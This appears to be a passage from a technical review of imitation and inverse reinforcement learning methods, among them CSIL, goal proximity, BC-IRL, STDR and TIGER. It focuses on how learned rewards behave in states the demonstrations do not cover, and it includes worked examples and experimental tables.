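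The R² penalty originally applied only to the expert's data, so the implied reward was unconstrained everywhere else. For a test with a shifted starting position, Garg and colleagues extended the penalty to the agent's own data and found that this helped. Like regularised cloning, the extended penalty pulls the implied reward for the agent's steps towards zero, which removes false rewards but doesn't add a slope towards the demonstrations.

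Value can still spread from the demonstrations to states they don't cover, as a small test with three states shows. The only demonstration never visits the third state, but the agent lands there by chance half the time. One action leads back to a demonstrated state, so value has to spread only one step. Over 100 steps, cloning earned 54 points on average, while SQIL and IQ-Learn both earned the maximum of 100.

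### A reward for which the clone is already optimal

Coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL), Watson and colleagues' own method, starts from an ordinary clone and derives a reward from it. It compares the clone, q(a|s), with a prior policy, p(a|s), which describes behaviour before any demonstrations and here gives every action the same probability. With a prior and a temperature α, the exp(Q) rule becomes

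q(a|s) = p(a|s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

Solving for Q and putting the result into the inverse soft Bellman equation gives

R(s, a) = α ln(q(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

The last two terms are reward shaping, so removing them leaves the best policy unchanged. What remains is the coherent reward:

r(s, a) = α ln(q(a|s)/p(a|s))

With two actions, the prior gives each a probability of 0.5. If the clone gives the expert's action a probability of 0.98 and α is 1, the reward is ln(0.98/0.5) = 0.67 for that action and −3.2 for the other. In an unseen state, the clone should give both actions a probability of 0.5, so both rewards are 0.

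The shaping argument strictly applies only to a policy that is optimal everywhere. An expert placed at cell 500 would presumably know which way to go, and the log-ratio of its policy would reward steps in that direction. The clone has no data there, so its log-ratio cannot reward the right steps. For cloned policies, Watson and colleagues offer a second theorem, which shows that cloning with a penalty for departing from the prior maximises a lower bound on an inverse reinforcement learning objective. They do not argue that the bound is tight.

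At temperature α, the clone is optimal in every state, including the unseen ones where it acts at random. The penalty for acting less randomly cancels the reward for copying the expert, so every state has a value of 0 and the agent gains nothing by returning to the demonstrations. In CSIL, the agent therefore practises at a lower temperature, β, which gives demonstrated states higher values than unseen ones. Watson and colleagues also had to penalise departures from the clone rather than from the uniform prior, because the policy otherwise diverged. They train the critic on the demonstrations before practice begins, so that an untrained critic does not immediately degrade the clone.

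### Building a network that returns to the prior

Watson and colleagues show that in unseen states, an ordinary policy network typically extrapolates to the most extreme actions available, often with great confidence. The log-ratio can therefore be strongly positive or negative in arbitrary places.

The replacement, HETSTAT, has a wide final layer of periodic functions, such as sine waves of many frequencies. The waves nearly line up for two similar states, so what the network learned in one carries over to the other. When two states are very different, the waves are out of step and their contributions tend to cancel, which leaves the prior. This works poorly when the layer has many inputs, because distances become less meaningful in high dimensions, so most of the experiments put a narrow layer of 12 units before it.

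The result is only approximately neutral, and an agent can exploit whatever false rewards remain, so CSIL keeps adjusting the reward during practice. It raises r on the demonstrations and minimises r − 1 + exp(−r) on the agent's data. This expression is smallest at r = 0, so the adjustment pulls the reward towards zero for a state and action that only the agent produces, whereas a discriminator would keep lowering it. The adjustment helped most when there were few demonstrations.

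### Safe but flat

CSIL deliberately sets the reward to zero in unseen states, so the reward there cannot draw the agent away from the expert, as a discriminator's slope may. Because a zero reward also cannot draw the agent back, CSIL relies on discounting to do so, as SQIL does.

In the corridor, an agent that copies the expert forever collects a reward of 0.67 per step, so cell 0 is worth 67 with γ = 0.99. At a temperature of 1, the odds of stepping towards the demonstrations from cell 500 are about 1.01 to 1, as with SQIL. Watson and colleagues used a temperature (β) of 0.01 for most of their walking robots. This would raise the odds to 2.4 to 1, compared with 3.7 to 1 for SQIL at the same temperature. Starting from a clone does not shorten the search for the demonstrated region either, because a clone that acts at random in unseen states wanders no faster than an untrained agent.

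An agent can even do better by staying outside the demonstrated states, where every step earns 0. In the two-action example, the penalty for a wrong action in a demonstrated state is almost five times the reward for a right one, so an agent that takes the expert's action less than about 83% of the time gets a negative average reward there. This problem should be temporary, because CSIL's agent starts as the clone and is usually accurate in demonstrated states. It could last longer if the clone were poor.

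### What CSIL's experiments found

Watson and colleagues first used two small environments where the effect of every action was known, so they could calculate values without exploration. One had four goals and random starts. The other had one start, one goal and a forbidden state with a large penalty. They trained the agent without wind, then tested it both without wind and with wind that pushed it off course. The fixed reward in the table separates demonstrated state-action pairs from all others, much as SQIL does.

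| Test | Expert | Cloning | Fixed reward | GAIL | IQ-Learn | CSIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals, calm | 0.266 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.253 | 0.244 | 0.257 |
| Four goals, wind | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| One goal, calm | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 |
| One goal, wind | 0.052 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.044 |

With one goal, every method in the table matched the expert in calm conditions, and their results differed only in wind. CSIL and the fixed reward both recovered well. When an agent can calculate values everywhere, zero reward in unseen states is apparently enough, and the log-ratio adds little.

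On four simulated robots, CSIL roughly matched the best earlier method, sometimes with a single demonstration from which the clone alone could not do the task. It did better than the adversarial methods at controlling a simulated hand with 27 dimensions. On the humanoid, the clone was poor even with all 200 available demonstrations, and CSIL learned to keep the robot upright only in some training runs. From camera images, CSIL solved the simpler arm tasks but could not fit a square nut over a peg, a task at which cloning from many demonstrations had also failed. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet predict when a clone will make a usable reward.

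CSIL also struggled offline with few demonstrations, as did every other method compared. Watson and colleagues attribute this to a lack of overlap between the stored data and the demonstrations, which makes the reward sparse. Of their robot experiments, this one comes closest to starting an agent far from the demonstrations, and it suggests that a neutral reward in those states hinders learning.

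A 2026 follow-up, *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, applied an improved version, CSIL++, to pi-0.5, a large robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence. CSIL++ kept the large model frozen and trained a small second policy, and the robot carried out the average of the two policies' actions. Success at a threading task rose from 14% to 92%. Of the methods tested, only CSIL++ never fell below the original model's performance on any of six simulated tasks, although another method did better at putting away a mug. CSIL++ made no significant progress on a long nut-assembly task, where 2,000 extra demonstrations helped more than practice did.

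On a real arm that had to push a cube along a track, CSIL++ was nearly perfect after about 28 minutes of practice. The same amount of extra demonstration data brought pi-0.5 to only about 50%. The cube slid off course easily, so the agent had to correct many small errors. The follow-up warns that CSIL++ learns more slowly from a weak clone and reinforces an expert's bad habits, such as hesitation.

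### The same reward in language models

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on example answers by raising the probability of each next token, a word or part of a word. This is behavioural cloning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, show that it is also a special case of IQ-Learn, with γ = 1 and no penalty on the size of the reward. For one example answer, IQ-Learn's objective is then

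Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s₀)

The value at the end of the answer is 0, so regrouping the other values turns this into Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)]. Each term is the log-probability of the expert's token, and fine-tuning maximises their sum.

Fine-tuning therefore trains Q-values that imply a reward for every token, but only up to shaping, because V has dropped out of the objective. Li and colleagues remove V from the reward too. Log-probabilities alone would favour short answers, since each extra token adds a negative number. They therefore subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

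r(s, a) = ln π_final(a|s) − ln π_half(a|s)

This is the coherent reward with α = 1 and the half-trained model as the prior. A token whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second half of fine-tuning gets a reward of 1.1, and one whose probability fell from 0.1 to 0.05 gets −0.7. Training on this reward pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving it. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a correct multiplier in a pay calculation from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward.

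The Dense-Path REINFORCE algorithm has the model write its own answers to the fine-tuning prompts. It scores each token by the undiscounted sum of rewards from that token to the end of the answer, and adjusts the token's probability in proportion to that score. The tests used four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 100,000 example answers. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' answers with those of the fine-tuned models on three sets of prompts, where a 50% win rate means no improvement. MT-Bench is a separate test scored from 1 to 10.

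| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | Arena-Hard, no baseline | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 46.4% | 5.74 → 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 44.9% | 6.83 → 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 40.3% | 5.23 → 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 48.1% | 5.32 → 5.54 |

The gains are moderate but appear on every model, and they disappear without the half-trained baseline. Giving the whole reward at the end of the answer worked less well, and on Mistral it made the model worse than fine-tuning alone. Restoring V to the reward cut Mistral's win rate on Arena-Hard from 60.7% to 51.8%. V adds noise because fine-tuning never determines it, although in theory restoring it should make no difference, since V only shapes the reward.

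### Text the model wrote itself

The model easily reaches unseen states in this setting. It starts from prompts that appear in the demonstrations, but the state includes every token written so far. Once the model writes a token that differs from the example answer, it is outside the demonstrated region in the strict sense, and it can't get back because it can't delete text. If the model had a 90% chance of matching the example at each token, only about one answer in 200 would still match after 50 tokens.

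An agent in the corridor can walk back to cell 0, but a language model partway through unfamiliar text can only continue it in a way that resembles a good answer, so its reward has to generalise to such text. The reward is the difference between two networks' log-probabilities. If the second half of fine-tuning hardly changed how the model continues unfamiliar text, the difference will be close to zero, as in CSIL. But nothing like HETSTAT ensures this, and the log-probabilities could differ for reasons unrelated to quality.

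Li and colleagues tried discount factors (γ) from 0.93 to 1, and γ = 1, which applies no discounting, worked best on all four models. Rewards were lower later in an answer even without discounting, and they declined more steeply with γ = 0.95.

Li and colleagues also prove two guarantees, but neither offers much protection in unfamiliar text. The first bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, but it requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, and the link between fine-tuning and IQ-Learn holds only without such a penalty. The second guarantees a true improvement if the gain in the learned reward exceeds 2H times the largest error in that reward, where H is the length of the answer. For a 500-token answer and a largest error of 0.01, the gain would have to exceed 10. The largest error is taken over all possible text, including text unlike any demonstration, so it could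 be far greater than 0.01.

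## Rewards tested from unseen starting points

CSIL leaves the reward at zero in unseen states because the demonstrations contain no information about them. Every method that infers a reward from demonstrations has this limit. Many different rewards explain the same demonstrations equally well, and these rewards can differ completely in states the demonstrations don't cover.

Two rewards for the corridor can differ so much that they increase in opposite directions outside the demonstrated region. In this example, the corridor ends at cell 1,000, and both rewards give +1 per step for copying the expert in the demonstrated region. In cell d outside it, an "inward" reward gives −d/1,000, which increases towards the demonstrations, and an "outward" reward gives −1 + d/1,000, which increases towards the far end. The expert's behaviour is the best available under both, because no cell outside the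 region earns more than 0.

An agent at cell 500 would walk in a different direction under each reward. With γ = 0.99 and the inward reward, walking to the demonstrations totals about −40 and walking to the far end about −60. With the outward reward, the same walks total about −59 and −40, so the agent should walk away from the demonstrations. More recordings from the demonstrated region could not show which reward the expert had in mind.

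### Averaging over every reward that fits

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give the modern statement of this ambiguity. They call the set of rewards consistent with an expert's behaviour the feasible set and sort earlier methods by how they choose from it. Many methods take any reward in the set, which works if that reward resembles the expert's real one. A more cautious method selects the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the set, but this is hard to compute and can be too conservative.

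Lazzati and Metelli prefer to choose the policy that does best on average over the set. They prove that this is also the best policy for the average reward, or centroid. The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. A common choice gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, but they show that this makes some expert policies more likely than others before any data arrive. They construct a weighting without that bias. For a deterministic expert, the centroid (after rescaling) is then

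- 1 for the expert's action in a state the expert visited
- 0 for any other action in such a state
- 1/A for every action in a state the expert never visited, where A is the number of actions

The 1/A reflects not knowing which of the A actions the expert would have taken there. Each is equally likely, so each has a 1/A chance of being worth 1.

In the corridor, A is 2 and every cell outside the demonstrated region earns 0.5 in both directions, because each inward reward in the set has an outward one that cancels it. Averaging over every reward the demonstrations allow therefore produces a reward plateau. Compared with SQIL, it also halves the advantage of stepping towards the region at every distance, because wandering forever is now worth 50 instead of 0, while copying the expert is still worth 100.

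The experiments used 10 × 10 grid worlds in which the agent knew the expert's policy exactly. In the new world the movement actions were reversed, so "left" moved the agent right, and some versions also blocked certain cells. The agent matched the expert's behaviour almost as closely as possible. But it could plan with full knowledge of a small world, so it never had to find the demonstrated states by exploring.

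For two models of experts who act partly at random, the centroid is based on the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. In one model, the centroid is ln π(a|s), which is CSIL's reward up to scale and a constant. The derivation assumes that the expert visits every state, so it does not establish what the reward should be in states the expert never visits.

A reward needs an additional assumption to guide an agent correctly from an unseen state. Several methods make an assumption about progress through the task, and some of their experiments moved the start or the goal.

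### Goal proximity

Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, assume that each recording ends when the task is complete. Later states are then closer to completion, and a network f(s) can learn to predict how close. The target for a state k steps before the end is δᵏ, with δ = 0.95 in most of their experiments. This gives a target of 1 for the final state, 0.60 for a state 10 steps before it, and 0.08 for a state 50 steps before it. The recordings need not include the expert's actions.

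The network first trains on the demonstrations alone. The agent then practises, and its reward for each step is the increase in predicted proximity, f(s′) − f(s). Between rounds of practice, the network retrains on the demonstrations and the agent's states, the latter all with a target of 0. These targets stop the agent from exploiting predictions that are too high in unfamiliar states, and Lee and colleagues found them crucial in every task.

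The zeros also bring back the problem of the perfect discriminator. If a state k steps from the goal makes up a share ρ_E of the expert's data and ρ_A of the agent's, and both count equally, the squared error is smallest at

f(s) = δᵏ · ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_A)

This is the perfect discriminator's score multiplied by the proximity, so it is 0 in any state that only the agent visits. Any guidance there must come from imperfect generalisation.

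Lee and colleagues argue that goal proximity generalises better than a discriminator, which can rely on irrelevant details. A network that predicts progress on a continuous scale must use features that change as the task advances, and these are more likely to mean the same thing in a new state.

To deal with uncertainty, the method trains five copies of the network and penalises the agent for visiting states where the copies disagree. The penalty improved results when a robot arm had to pick up an object and when a simulated hand had to rotate a block, but made little difference elsewhere. It can't catch a false prediction when all five copies make the same mistake.

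In successful runs, the method's prediction f rose on two tasks but fell on a third. For a four-legged robot that had to reach a target, f rose from 0.16 to 0.81. For the arm picking up an object, it rose only from 0.015 to 0.072 because retraining with zeros had lowered the scores. Their order was still right. For the hand, f fell from 0.46 to 0.006 even though the agent completed the task, which it had learned to do differently from the expert.

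### Why reward the increase?

If the reward at each step were f itself, the agent could collect reward forever by waiting near the goal. Rewarding the increase in f instead means the agent has to move to gain reward, and it loses about as much if it moves back.

This comes close to potential-based shaping, the kind of reward shaping that CSIL leaves out of its reward because it never changes the best policy. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

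F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. Over a whole run, the discounted total of these additions is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential except Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run never ends, or if Φ is 0 where it ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

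Shaping can deliver a signal earlier but cannot make it larger in the end, because it leaves the differences between the values of actions unchanged. With a potential of 100 × 0.99^d added to SQIL's reward in the corridor, a step from cell 100 towards the demonstrations earns 0 immediately, while a step away earns −0.73. Without shaping, SQIL's agent could learn this difference only after finding the demonstrated region. From cell 500, a step away still earns only −0.013.

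Exact shaping would also be useless as the only reward, since every policy would get the same total. Goal proximity avoids this by leaving out γ and not setting f to 0 at the goal. Leaving out γ amounts to adding (1 − γ)f(s′) at each step, a small reward for being near the goal. It also leaves a tiny incentive to move back and forth, though finishing the task earns far more. With γ = 0.99, a trip from f = 0.2 to f = 0.5 and back gains 0.3 and then loses 0.3 × 0.99, for a net gain of 0.003.

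Even with perfect generalisation, the exponential targets limit how far from the goal the method can guide the agent. If the goal were at cell 0, f at cell 500 would be below 10⁻¹¹ with δ = 0.95, and the agent would again be on a plateau. Lee and colleagues also tried targets that fall linearly with the number of remaining steps, which would keep the same slope at any distance. These did as well as the exponential targets or slightly worse, but most of the tasks had episodes of only 50 or 60 steps.

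### Fewer demonstrations and noisier starts

Two of the six tasks required navigating a grid or a maze. For these, Lee and colleagues used demonstrations that covered 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the cases. In the grid, each case was a pair of start and goal positions. In the maze, they divided the floor into 6 × 6 cells and recorded the expert only from some starting cells to some goal cells. The agent then had to handle starts and goals anywhere.

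In the other tasks, the agent's initial state varied more than the expert's. For the robot arm, the object and its target could appear in an area up to twice as large. The four-legged robot started with its joints in slightly random positions, which the demonstrations did not include. The hand started with the block further from its usual angle.

A version of GAIL whose discriminator sees only the current state did well when the demonstrations covered everything or the noise was low, but got worse as coverage fell. Goal proximity was more consistent across all the settings. Spectral normalisation improved the discriminator, but goal proximity still did better on most tasks, except the hand, where the discriminator's termination bias happened to suit the task. SQIL was unstable in these experiments and often collapsed, unlike in Reddy and colleagues' tests from unfamiliar starts.

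These results favour a reward based on progress when the demonstrations leave gaps. The gaps were probably small, though, because demonstrations covering even a quarter of the possible starts and goals, scattered over a maze, cross much of it. An agent from an unseen start may have needed only a few steps to reach a demonstrated route.

### BC-IRL: judging a reward by the policy it trains

A goal-proximity reward measures something chosen in advance. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead judge a reward by whether a policy trained on it acts as the expert did.

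They developed it in response to maximum-entropy methods, a large family that includes AIRL. These methods assume that the probability of a whole trajectory τ is exp(R(τ))/Z, where R(τ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. They fit the reward by minimising

−R(τ_expert) + ln Z

The loss falls when the demonstrated trajectories score higher and when all others score lower. Suppose there are ten possible routes and the expert took one. If all ten score 0, the demonstrated route has a probability of 10%. Raising its score to 5 raises the probability to 94%, and a score of 10 raises it to 99.96%. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but ranking an undemonstrated route that ends beside the goal above one that ends far away does not lower it. The learned reward is therefore high along the demonstrations and almost uniformly low everywhere else.

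BC-IRL uses two nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, the agent practises with the current reward and updates its policy by reinforcement learning.
2. In the outer loop, a cloning loss compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states. The program traces this error back through the policy update and adjusts the reward so that the same practice would have produced a closer match.

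For example, the expert might move 0.5 units to the right in a state where the updated policy moves only 0.3. If a higher reward for states further right would have made the updated policy move 0.35, the outer loop raises that reward. The cloning loss never changes the policy directly.

The program must calculate how the policy update depends on the reward. This is possible with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy using the rewards of recent runs, but not with soft actor-critic (SAC), in which the reward affects the policy only through the critic. To save time, Szot and colleagues make one policy update per reward update, starting from the previous policy.

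As the agent explores, the reward is also trained on states outside the demonstrations. The ambiguity remains, however, because the cloning loss evaluates the policy only in demonstrated states. A false reward elsewhere can go uncorrected if it does not change how the agent acts in the demonstrated states. BC-IRL also has no data from cell 500 if the agent starts where the expert did and never reaches that cell while the reward is being trained.

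### Moving the start and the goal

In Szot and colleagues' first test, a point had to reach the centre of a plane in five steps, with four demonstrations from different directions. After learning a reward, they discarded the policy and trained a new one on that reward, either from the familiar starting points or from new ones that did not overlap with them. The table gives the final squared distance from the goal, with standard errors over three runs. The four methods listed below BC-IRL all use a maximum-entropy objective.

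| Method | Familiar starts | New starts |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| Exact maximum entropy | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| AIRL | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

BC-IRL's reward was shaped like a bowl centred on the goal, so it guided the point from anywhere on the plane. AIRL's was shaped like an X along the four recordings. The clearest evidence that this shape hurts comes from f-IRL, which worked from the familiar starts and failed from the new ones. Guided cost learning failed from both, and the exact method did about equally well from both, so their scores are little help in judging the effect of new starts. AIRL's runs varied too much for a firm conclusion.

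The point also came within 0.08 of the goal when it trained on AIRL's reward for 15 million steps instead of 5 million. The plateau between the arms of the X slowed learning, but all four arms meet at the goal, so an agent that wandered onto one could follow it inwards.

The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to move its gripper to within 10 cm of a goal in 20 steps. The 100 demonstrations had goals in a cube with 20 cm sides. The new goals came from larger cubes, with sides of 25, 40 and 55 cm, and the starting states also varied more. One version of the test included cases from the demonstrations' range, and the other excluded them. The table compares new policies trained in the new setting using a learned reward to policies transferred there without further training.

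| New setting | BC-IRL, reward | AIRL, reward | BC-IRL, policy | Cloning, policy | GAIL, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases included, 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 94% | 86% | 88% |
| Familiar cases included, 0.4 m | 100% | 94% | 70% | 56% | 58% |
| Familiar cases included, 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 48% | 35% | 37% |
| Only unseen cases, 0.25 m | 100% | 98% | 87% | 73% | 76% |
| Only unseen cases, 0.4 m | 100% | 88% | 70% | 52% | 54% |
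| Only unseen cases, 0.55 m | 78% | 34% | 49% | 39% | 42% |

This is close to the staged test that SQIL never had. AIRL's reward works at 0.4 metres but fails at 0.55, where agents trained on it do no better than a cloned policy. BC-IRL's reward works at greater distances before it starts to fail, although its success rates in the hardest settings varied by about 15 points between runs. BC-IRL's advantage over cloning and GAIL comes partly from practice, since their policies got none in the new setting. The comparison with AIRL is fairer because both rewards were used to train new policies there.

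The difference was smaller in a third test, which used a three-fingered robot and a single demonstration. From the most varied starting points, the final error was 0.006 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.012 with AIRL's.

All three tasks consist of moving something to a point, and a bowl-shaped reward is nearly ideal for that. Szot and colleagues repeated the point test with an obstacle in the way and reached the same conclusion, so BC-IRL is not limited to symmetrical bowls. A task with several stages would be a harder test of whether its rewards extend correctly to unseen states.

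### Filling in progress between familiar states

In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) criticize goal proximity for assigning a target of 0 to states the expert never visited. They consider an expert who knows the task but has a clumsy interface, such as a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time. The robot could take a shorter route through states the expert never visited, but the zero targets discourage it from doing so.

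Their method, LfCD-GRIP, replaces some of the zeros with estimates. It runs the proximity network several times on each state, with a random part of the network switched off each time, and treats the state as familiar if the predictions vary no more than they do for the expert's states. When the agent's path leaves one familiar state and later reaches another, the method estimates targets for the states between them. Suppose the two familiar states have proximities corresponding to 30 and 10 remaining steps, and the agent took 10 steps between them. The state halfway along then counts as 20 steps from the goal and gets a target of 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

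The method interpolates along the agent's path, so the proximity depends on how many steps the agent took rather than on how similar the states look. This avoids the error in the folded corridor, where two cells were close in space but many steps apart. Early in training, the method still replaces most estimates with 0, then gradually replaces fewer. Without this gradual change, false estimates spread and the agent failed to learn to pick up an object.

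In a grid where the expert could move only horizontally and vertically, the demonstrated route took 32 steps and the best diagonal route took 24. LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2 steps and was the only method to beat the expert. In a maze where the expert could accelerate at only a tenth of the robot's maximum, the expert took about 264 steps, goal proximity took 113 and LfCD-GRIP took about 100. Adding a per-step penalty to goal proximity reduced its count only to 111, with the best of three penalties. On a real arm, LfCD-GRIP picked up a cube in 12 seconds, while a cloned policy that had copied the joystick's slow movements took 100 seconds.

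The method was sensitive to some settings. With 10 rounds of initial training on the demonstrations instead of 2, the average in the grid rose to 33.5 steps, slightly worse than the expert's.

Li and colleagues changed which actions the agent could take, but they did not deliberately move its start away from the demonstrations. Their interpolation requires a familiar state at both ends of a route. A shortcut meets this requirement, but a route that starts at cell 500 has a familiar state only at its end, so the cells along the way would keep a target of 0. The network might become confident about the starting cell after seeing it many times with a target of 0, and interpolation could then build a slope from there. It is an open question whether this happens in practice.

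### Stages, and a check for unfamiliar images

A single measure of progress can mislead an agent in a task with several stages. For example, a gripper that moves towards the place where an object belongs has made no progress if it left the object behind. In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore score the stage of the task and the progress within that stage separately.

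Their method (STDR) starts with 30 expert videos per task. A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, divides each video into K stages, such as approaching, grasping and placing. One network then learns to recognise the stage from a short sequence of images, and another learns to predict progress p within the stage, from 0 to 1. The reward before success is

(k + p)/K

where k is the number of completed stages. With four stages, an agent halfway through the third earns 2.5/4 = 0.625. Success itself earns 1, which the environment has to report.

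Both networks could return high scores for images unlike any in the videos, so STDR checks how familiar the images are. A separate network tries to reconstruct them, and if its error is too large, the stage resets to the first one. As the current image becomes less familiar, the progress score relies more on the most similar expert images, and beyond a fixed distance the score drops to 0. A further check lets the task advance past the grasping stage only when the gripper appears to hold the object. Without this check, agents often moved on with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

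Yang and colleagues tested STDR on 14 simulated tasks, and it beat two rewards based on image similarity on all of them. The success rates on three tasks with a cube were as follows:

| Reward or method | Pull cube | Push cube | Pick up cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDR | 96% | 94% | 63% |
| Hand-written detailed reward | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Reward for success only | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Cloning from the same videos' demonstrations | 12% | 13% | 6% |

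STDR matched the hand-written reward on pulling and pushing but not on picking up, where a good grasp matters most. The cloned policy did not learn by trial and error, so its low scores do not measure the quality of the reward. Yang and colleagues tested the reward on a real arm only by scoring recorded videos. The reward rose steadily in successful attempts and stayed low in failed ones, such as when the arm dropped the object.

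The check for unfamiliar images has the same drawback as Xu and Denil's filter, since an agent that starts far from the demonstrations would again receive a flat reward. The experiments varied the starting positions in some tasks but did not test starts that the checks would reject. If success ended the episode, an agent could also earn more by staying where the reward is 0.9 than by finishing the task for a single reward of 1.

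### TIGER: short-range targets from a cloned policy

Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, take the direction of progress from a cloned policy. Their method, TIGER, leaves the clone fixed and never lets it control the robot during practice. The clone looks at the current situation and predicts the next several actions, and TIGER works out where these would take the gripper. That position and orientation become a target for the next few steps. The closeness of the gripper to the target is

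m = exp(−λ_p · distance) · exp(−λ_q · angle)

where the λs set how fast closeness falls. The agent earns the increase in m at each step, and then the clone supplies a new target.

An exponential reward normally fades far from the demonstrations, but here the target is always only a few steps away, so the reward could be as strong at cell 500 as at cell 5. However, the direction in which it guides the agent depends entirely on the clone, whose actions in unseen states can be arbitrary. Asayesh and colleagues acknowledge that consistently misleading predictions can bias the agent.

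Because TIGER's target keeps moving, an agent that follows a series of targets in a circle can earn reward for progress on every lap, whereas potential-based shaping rewards would cancel over a round trip. To limit this effect, TIGER also gives the agent the task's true reward for success, and scales the two so that all the guidance in a failed episode adds up to at most about two-thirds of the success reward.

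The table compares TIGER with the clone and with IBRL, an earlier method in which the clone proposes actions during practice. TIGER used IBRL's learning algorithm in these tests. The first two tasks were simulated. In the other two, a real robot arm had to insert an object into a slot that was either still or rotating.

| Task | Cloning | IBRL | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting shapes | 10% | 78% | 93% |
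| Hanging a tool | 50% | 0% | 79% |
| Insertion, still slot | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Insertion, rotating slot | 10% | 77.5% | 90% |

On tool hanging, IBRL reached 50% during training before its performance collapsed. TIGER's result on this task also depended on the learning algorithm, since it reached only 21% with a different one. In shape sorting, the clone failed mostly at the final insertion, so its earlier predictions could still guide the agent through most of the task.

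Asayesh and colleagues also compared TIGER with ReWiND and Robometer, two learned rewards that estimate progress from video, using the same demonstrations and learning algorithm for all three. TIGER reached 92% at pulling an object with a stick, compared with 84% for ReWiND and 60% for Robometer. The figures for fitting a square nut over a peg were 87%, 74% and 71%, respectively. The differences were small on two easier tasks.

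The rotating slot is the best test of unseen states, because the 50 demonstrations contained only still slots. Both of TIGER's training runs reached the final stage of practice within 26,000 steps, or about three hours, but only one of IBRL's two did. That IBRL run still scored 77.5% without TIGER's reward for progress, so the agent must have learned much of the new behaviour from practice and the true reward for success, which an agent with only demonstrations does not have.

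## Changing where the agent starts and what it practises

Most of the methods so far try to make the reward more informative. Another approach keeps the reward simple and changes what the agent experiences. On this view, an agent that starts far from the demonstrations fails because it never finds them. Once it has experienced a route to them, or has data about one, value can propagate back along that route even if every step earns 0.

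### A search through every path

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) show how many attempts the search can take in the worst case. Their example is a tree in which the agent chooses a branch at each level. The expert always turns left, and the only reward is at the leftmost leaf. With two branches and a depth of 20, the tree has 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million. An agent that learns only from the reward gets 0 at every other leaf, so a failed attempt doesn't help it choose among the leaves it hasn't tried. Even if it never tries the same leaf twice, it needs about 500,000 attempts on average, and each extra level doubles that number.

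In general, with A actions and T steps, the amount of practice needed can grow in proportion to Aᵀ. This bound applies to methods that search for a good policy from the usual start each time the reward changes, as most inverse reinforcement learning does. In the corridor, a wrong step takes only one step to undo, so the number of steps spent wandering grows more slowly, with the square of the distance.

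Cloning would solve the tree immediately, since a single recording shows the right turn at every level. A more informative reward would also solve it. If the agent received some reward for every left turn on the expert's path, it would only have to compare two actions at each of 20 levels. The agent needs an exponential amount of exploration when a method uses the demonstrations only to build a reward, and that reward is 0 until the end.

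### Starting practice inside the demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues avoid the search with resets, which place the agent in a state from a recording and let it practise from there. One of their algorithms works backwards from the last step. It places the agent where the expert was at that step and learns which action to take. It then moves one step earlier, tries different actions, and follows the policy already learned for the rest of the run. In the tree, this means comparing two actions at each of 20 levels, which takes 40 trials instead of a million. In general, the practice needed for each of the T steps grows with T³A² instead of Aᵀ. A second algorithm trains one policy for all steps by starting each run at a random point in the recordings.

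Resets can hide serious errors. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, and the policy has a 10% chance of an irreversible mistake at the first step. Only one practice run in 100 starts there, so the average error during practice is 0.001 per step. But in real use every run starts there, and the agent loses 10% of the total reward on average. This is the same T²ε growth that Ross and colleagues found for cloning.

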